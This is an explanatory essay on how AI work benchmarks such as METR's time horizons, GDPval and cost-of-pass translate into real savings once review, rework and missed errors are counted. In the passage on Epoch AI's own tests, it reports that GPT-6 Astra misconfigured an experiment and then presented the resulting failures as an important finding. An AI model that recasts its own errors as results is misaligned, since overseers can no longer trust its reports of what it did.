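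Moss calls the first figure "typical" and the second "marginal", and considers the marginal one more useful because people rarely know in advance how hard a task will be for AI. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. In Moss's model it is 21 minutes by the typical definition and 0.8 minutes by the marginal one.

Kwa replied that METR's figure is already close to marginal. METR fits its curve to every attempt at tasks of about an hour, easy or hard, so its estimate in this example would be near 68%, not 80%. This variation in difficulty flattens the fitted slope, which shortens the 80% time horizon without any further correction. Moss accepted that METR's figures aren't typical in this sense, but doubted that they are truly marginal.

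Barry agreed that the marginal definition is the right one, but his statistical model of METR's data put the 80% time horizons of recent AI models about twice as high as METR did. Nearly three in ten tasks have an expert's estimate of how long they take instead of a usable timed measurement. Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, and Barry suspects that this is why Moss's figures are so low.

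Nguyen and Fithian's later results are also evidence against a tenfold error. Their fuller model averages over differences in difficulty, as Moss recommends. For the strongest AI models, it produces nearly the same success curves as a version of METR's equation that ignores these differences. If ignoring them made 80% time horizons ten times too long, the curves should be far apart.

Kwa agrees that the 80% figures are weak, but for a different reason. METR's equation has only two adjustable numbers per model, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a new model passes a few very long tasks, its fitted curve can flatten, which can lower its 80% time horizon even though the model is no worse on short tasks.

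### Trends and single tasks

Most of these problems, like errors in the task lengths, affect time horizons more than their growth. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the trend more than any single time horizon. Kwa still defends the long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months, but calls the individual figures imprecise. Success grew at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of METR's tasks. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons themselves were very different.

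The shape of the trend is less certain. Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate for the same period, but curves with accelerating growth fitted the data equally well. Moss projected that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one working month in September 2028 with steady exponential growth, or in November 2027 with the fastest of the accelerating curves.

None of this helps much in predicting whether a model will succeed at a single task. A model with a 40-hour time horizon and a slope of 0.8 has a predicted success rate of 89% on a three-hour task, but its real chance could be close to zero if the task depends on reading a screen or making a difficult judgement. A manager would learn more by running the model on a few similar jobs than by looking up how long they take people.

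The prediction is weakest for tasks that an AI must get right almost every time. Kwa gives 98% as an example of the success rate that some work requires before it is worth automating. In the worked example, the equation gives the model with a 4-hour time horizon a 98% time horizon of less than two minutes. Nobody can check such a figure with METR's tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, and if 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's 99% time horizon would come out as zero.

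Benchmark designers can test whether hours track difficulty on their own tasks. Following Nguyen and Fithian, they can estimate each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of many models, then plot it against human time. If the line is steep and the points scatter little, a model credited with more hours has probably also done harder work. If the line is flat, the hours measure only how much human work the model can do. Designers can also plot difficulty against task value. That plot may look different, since a lawyer's ten-hour task has a higher value than a clerk's but isn't necessarily harder for AI.

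## Can the dollar total be read as money saved or earned?

The dollar total can't be read as money saved or earned. It is what it would cost to have people do the tasks a model passes. To find the money saved, an employer has to subtract the cost of running the model, checking its work and redoing whatever fails. In OpenAI's figures for GDPval, GPT-5's attempts cost 474 times less than the experts' work, but the saving was only about 15% after review and rework. The model hasn't earned the total either, because no client paid for its work.

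### How GDPval uses wages

Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's occupations partly by total wages. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. An occupation qualified if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with more weight on tasks that are frequent, important or relevant to the job. The 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

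Wages also determine the task values. The professionals who wrote the tasks reported how long each one takes in real work, and other specialists in the occupation checked the figures and corrected errors. The times are therefore reviewed self-reports, not timed baselines. Multiplying them by median wages gives these values:

| | All 1,320 tasks | The 220 public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 4 hours | 5 hours |
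| Mean time | 8.6 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Median value | $147 | $175 |
| Mean value | $391 | $398 |
| Highest value | $32,029 | $4,114 |

The dollar values of the 1,320 tasks in GDPval's full set add up to about $517,000, and a single task makes up 6% of that. OpenAI doesn't weight GDPval's scores by these values. If it did, the effective number of tasks would fall to about 110.

An expert in the occupation sees the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranks them. At launch, each model did every public task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. A comparison took over an hour on average, and human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Graders may still have recognised some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

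When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports much higher scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) don't include GDPval.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* tests more recent models on OpenAI's tasks but compares them with each other. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1,866, though its lead over Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro was within the margin of error. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Claude's 266-point lead means its work would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek's. Because the rating doesn't compare models with people, an employer can't use it to work out what the model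 would save.

### What remains of "100 times faster"

According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, early GDPval results showed that models can do certain professional tasks about 100 times faster than experts, at a fraction of the cost. Ratios of this size come from dividing the expert's time and cost by the model's time and cost per attempt, so they count a failed attempt as finished work. In the cost analysis by Patwardhan and colleagues, an expert takes 404 minutes on average and costs $361. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, which implies about four and a half minutes and $0.76 per attempt.

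The researchers then calculated what happens if an expert reviews each attempt and does the task from scratch when the model's work isn't good enough. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time, so the expert had to redo 61% of the tasks:

average cost = $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

$361 ÷ $307 = 1.18

| Model | Success rate | Times cheaper, attempts only | Times cheaper, with review and redoing | Times faster, with review and redoing |
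|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

GPT-4o looks like the best bargain when we count only its attempts, but using it costs more than having an expert do everything.

On the same figures, a dollar total can differ greatly from the saving. At $361 each, the 220 public tasks would cost about $79,400. If GPT-5's successes are of average value, it would be credited with $31,000 of work. Running the model and reviewing all 220 attempts costs $19,100, so the saving is $11,900. GPT-4o would be credited with $9,900 of work, but running it and reviewing its attempts would cost $18,900.

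The saving grows if the expert can ask for another attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that GPT-5 would be 1.63 times cheaper than an expert if someone kept retrying until it succeeded. But this assumes that every retry has the same 39% chance of success, and models tended to fail the same METR tasks repeatedly. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of the tasks and always failed on the rest, even one retry would raise the average cost to $360 and eliminate the saving.

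In other ways, the calculation understates how much the models could save. It counts a model's work as a success only if an expert rates it better than a person's, but an employer may need only something usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's failures, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. They preferred the model's work in another 23%, and considered the rest acceptable but weaker than the human version. If an employer redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, the average cost would be about $151, and using GPT-5 would be 2.4 times cheaper than using the expert.

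Better models increase the saving, but the cost of review limits it. With a success rate of 84.9%, the same review cost and attempts that are still nearly free, the work would be about 2.6 times cheaper than an expert's. Even a model that never failed would be only 4.2 times cheaper if someone still spent $86 checking each result. OpenAI later said that GPT-5.2's outputs cost less than 1% of what the experts cost, as quoted by the website Briefly, but that figure also excludes the cost of review.

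### The break-even rule

The calculation leads to a simple rule for any task. Let T be the expert completion time, W the hourly wage, c the cost of an attempt, r the hours needed to check it and p the success rate:

cost without AI = TW

cost with AI = c + rW + (1 − p)TW

AI saves money when the second amount is smaller, which means:

p > (c + rW) ÷ (TW)

If the attempt costs almost nothing, the required success rate is simply r ÷ T, the checking time divided by the time needed to do the task. With GDPval's average review of 109 minutes, it depends heavily on the length of the task:

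| Expert completion time | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | AI can't save money |
| 2 hours | 91% |
| 4 hours | 45% |
| 7 hours | 26% |
| 20 hours | 9% |

A model can therefore fail most seven-hour tasks and still save money, while one that passes 85% of two-hour tasks loses money. In practice, short tasks usually take less time to check. If checking always took a quarter of the expert's time, the required success rate would be 25% at every length. Models also did best on GDPval's shortest tasks, so they are less likely to reach the required rate on long tasks, even though it is lower.

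The cost of an attempt isn't always negligible. In Artificial Analysis's November 2026 results for legal tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting cost $39.84 per task and GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.92. At the median lawyer's wage of $76.76 an hour, $39.84 adds 26 percentage points to the success rate needed on a two-hour task and 7 points on a seven-hour one.

On small jobs, the cost of checking the work can cancel out much of the saving. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people with AI agents, which are models that carry out a job in many steps. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. People charged $24.79 per task on average, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39. But if checking each result costs $10, the agent needs a success rate of (2.39 + 10) ÷ 24.79, or about 50%, before it saves any money.

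The rule also has to account for who checks the AI's work. If a junior employee on $50 an hour would have done a seven-hour task, but only a senior colleague on $150 an hour can check the AI's version, the required success rate triples from 26% to 78%. A supervisor might also have spent the same 109 minutes checking the work of an equally senior colleague. Adding that review to the cost of the human's work lowers the required success rate from 26% to 21%.

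Repairing a failed attempt can be much cheaper than starting again. If checking takes a quarter as long as the original task and repair takes half as long, AI saves money even if every attempt fails, because the expert spends three-quarters of the time the task would otherwise take.

### Errors that the check misses

So far, the rule assumes that the check finds every serious error. Suppose that a share m of attempts contains an error that slips through, beyond those a person would have made, and that each one costs L. The condition becomes:

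p > (c + rW + mL) ÷ (TW)

A seven-hour task at $50 an hour costs $350, and checking an attempt costs $91. If one attempt in 100 leads to a $5,000 loss, the expected loss is $50 per attempt, and the success rate needed to break even rises from 26% to 40%. If the loss at those odds is more than about $26,000, no success rate is high enough.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost comparison leaves out such losses. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or 1.8% of all tasks, as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. If the reviewer missed one in ten of these errors, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed error would cancel the $54 GPT-5 saves per task.

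Checking longer catches more errors, but another hour at $50 is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $50 of expected losses. A company might reasonably glance at a draft for an internal meeting and spend hours checking a tax filing, even though both tasks took the AI a few minutes.

### The cost of one correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and accuracy in a single figure, the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

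cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability of success

If an attempt costs $0.50 and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer takes four attempts on average and costs $2. If the model can never solve the problem, the cost is infinite.

For comparison, the researchers estimate what an expert would charge. They assume that a qualified person almost always succeeds, so they calculate the human cost-of-pass by multiplying time by an hourly rate. A customer-service request that takes six minutes at $20.59 an hour costs $2.06. A graduate-level science question that takes 35 minutes at $100 an hour costs $58. This assumption can overstate human performance, since Barton's junior accountants scored about 37% on average.

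Erol and colleagues then pick the cheapest option for each problem, whether a model or a person. With models released by January 2025, this reduced the average cost on 16 airline and retail customer-service tasks from $2.06 to $0.73.

Choosing between a model and an expert for each problem avoids a misleading average. On a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o cost about $0.01 per attempt and succeeded 14.58% of the time, which works out to $0.07 per correct answer. But GPT-4o never solved most of the problems, so someone who needed all of them solved would still have to pay an expert $20 for each unsolved problem. With both GPT-4o and an expert available, the average cost was $14.01 per problem.

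The expert's wage can also change which model is cheapest. On the science questions, o1, the more accurate model, was slightly cheaper overall than o3-mini at US rates ($8.07 against $8.18). At Indian rates, o3-mini was cheaper ($4.13 against $4.24), because turning to an expert after a failure cost about half as much.

Cost-of-pass has a more serious weakness if it leaves out the cost of checking answers. Erol and colleagues had a cheap model guess at random on the science questions, which are multiple choice. This cost $0.00021 per question, against $8.07 for the best real contender. The guesser is useless in practice because someone would have to work out which of its answers were correct.

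Adding the cost of a check to every attempt solves this problem:

cost of an accepted result = (c + rW) ÷ p

It can also reverse a ranking. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compares four coding agents on 300 tasks:

| Agent | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost-of-pass | With a $10.90 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 76.67% | $0.520 | $0.679 | $14.89 |
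| Cheapest | 65.67% | $0.102 | $0.156 | $16.75 |

The last column adds ten minutes of a software developer's time for checking, at $65.38 an hour. The cheapest agent looks more than four times better without the check but worse with it, because each failure wastes a person's time. The differences can be large even before checking. In the legal results from Artificial Analysis, a pass cost about $553 with Claude Fable 5.2, which passed 7.2% of the tasks, and $17 with GPT-6.2 Sol, which passed 11.1%.

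*DelegateEval* (2026) proposes a fuller measure for AI services, the cost per accepted delivery. This is everything spent, including setup, the client's own time, expert review, maintenance and unfinished jobs, divided by the number of results the client accepts. A $5,000 setup cost adds $50 per result if the client accepts 100 results, but $0.50 if the client accepts 10,000.

### Complete instructions and no client

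Even a careful calculation can be wrong if the benchmark's tasks are easier to hand over than real work. Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index in February 2026 and found that all three consist of self-contained tasks. The model receives complete instructions once, works alone and submits a result. It can't ask the client what they want or respond to comments on a draft, and it doesn't have to know the company's policies or strategy.

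GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files the task requires. APEX-Agents adds duplicates, half-finished projects and other irrelevant material, though it's hard to say how closely this resembles the files in a real office.

To test how much the instructions matter, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

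Someone therefore has to write those details down, which takes time that the benchmark's cost doesn't include. A colleague who already knows the client may need one sentence where the AI needs a page. If writing the page takes an extra hour, the success rate needed on a seven-hour task rises from 26% to 40%.

Epoch AI has since tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. Hong and colleagues report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

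That doesn't mean they did 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

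Suppose such a task takes an employee eight hours. Partial credit would value the AI's contribution at 65% of the wage, or 5.2 hours' pay. If the employee needs an hour to check the result and three to fix it, the AI saves four hours. If the employee has to rerun the experiment from the beginning, the AI saves no time and the employee loses the hour spent checking.

### The case for isolated tasks

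Brand and Burnham still expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. They compare the likely effect to that of coding agents on programmers, who now spend less time writing code and more time planning, delegating and checking. A model can be useful to an accountant without replacing them if it can take a spreadsheet and return a good one.

OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, makes a similar argument in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. He expects workers to hand some tasks to models and spend the time on more valuable ones. OpenAI also reports that its finance team used AI to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks faster than the year before, and that an employee who automated weekly business reports saved 5 to 10 hours a week. OpenAI sells the product and chose these examples, but the savings were on real work.

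Epoch's test also provides some support. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. We would expect isolated tasks to matter in this way, because a model's success on one kind of task brings little benefit until the model is reliable enough for people to start delegating that task.

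The disagreement is mostly about how easily people can divide their work into tasks like these. A monthly chart in a standard format is easy to hand over and quick to check, while choosing which experiment to run next depends on conversations and past failures that nobody has written down. A higher GDPval score is therefore good evidence that a model will be more helpful with work like the chart, but it doesn't measure how many hours of that work an employer has.

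### From a sample to the economy

A benchmark's total is what it would cost to pay experts to do each task its designers chose, once. People in GDPval's 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year, and GPT-5.5 scores 84.9%. Multiplying the two to conclude that AI could do $2.5 trillion of work a year would be valid only if the tasks were a fair sample of everything those people are paid to do, and if checking the AI's work cost nothing.

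GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, regardless of how many people work in it. Suppose one occupation has 3 million workers and another has 100,000, with the same pay, and a model passes 30% of the first occupation's tasks and 90% of the second's. Its average score across the two is 60%, but weighting by the number of workers gives 32%.

GDPval's tasks aren't a random sample of the hours worked in each occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that involves talking to other people, private personal information, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Wan and colleagues find that, apart from basic limits of chatbots such as being unable to do physical work, privacy and proprietary systems are the main obstacles to further time savings. GDPval therefore omits some of the work where AI is hardest to use.

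To estimate a year's savings, we need to know how often each kind of task occurs. If N is that number, each kind of task contributes:

annual saving = N × (pTW − rW − c)

The part in brackets is the saving on one task, and it's positive only when the success rate is above the break-even point. An employer wouldn't use AI for the other tasks, so those tasks contribute no savings.

A hypothetical company pays $50 an hour for two kinds of work. A report takes seven hours to write and 109 minutes to check, and the model succeeds 60% of the time. A customer request takes one hour to answer and 20 minutes to check, and the model succeeds 90% of the time. If attempts are nearly free, the model saves an average of $119 per report and $28 per request. The report saves about four times as much as the request, but has seven times the weight in a benchmark with one task of each kind.

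| Company | Reports a year | Requests a year | Saved on reports | Saved on requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10,000 | $11,900 | $283,300 |
| B | 1,000 | 500 | $119,200 | $14,200 |

The benchmark's results wouldn't distinguish the two companies. The US government's occupational database rates how often workers do each task, and GDPval used those ratings when deciding which occupations were digital, but didn't use them to weight its scores. The ratings also don't measure how many hours each task takes per year.

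Another limit is that GDPval covers few of the 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks that Wan and colleagues count in that database. It includes fewer than 5% of the occupations, although these are among the largest by total pay, and its public tasks involve 208 of the listed tasks, or about 1%. Wan and colleagues used AI-written requests to create tests for every occupation at a far lower cost, but they consider GDPval's tasks better in quality and closer to finished work.

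Time savings do not guarantee higher productivity or job losses. An employee on a fixed salary who finishes five hours early each week costs the employer as much as before. The employer saves or earns money only if it fills those hours with other useful work or pays for fewer hours.
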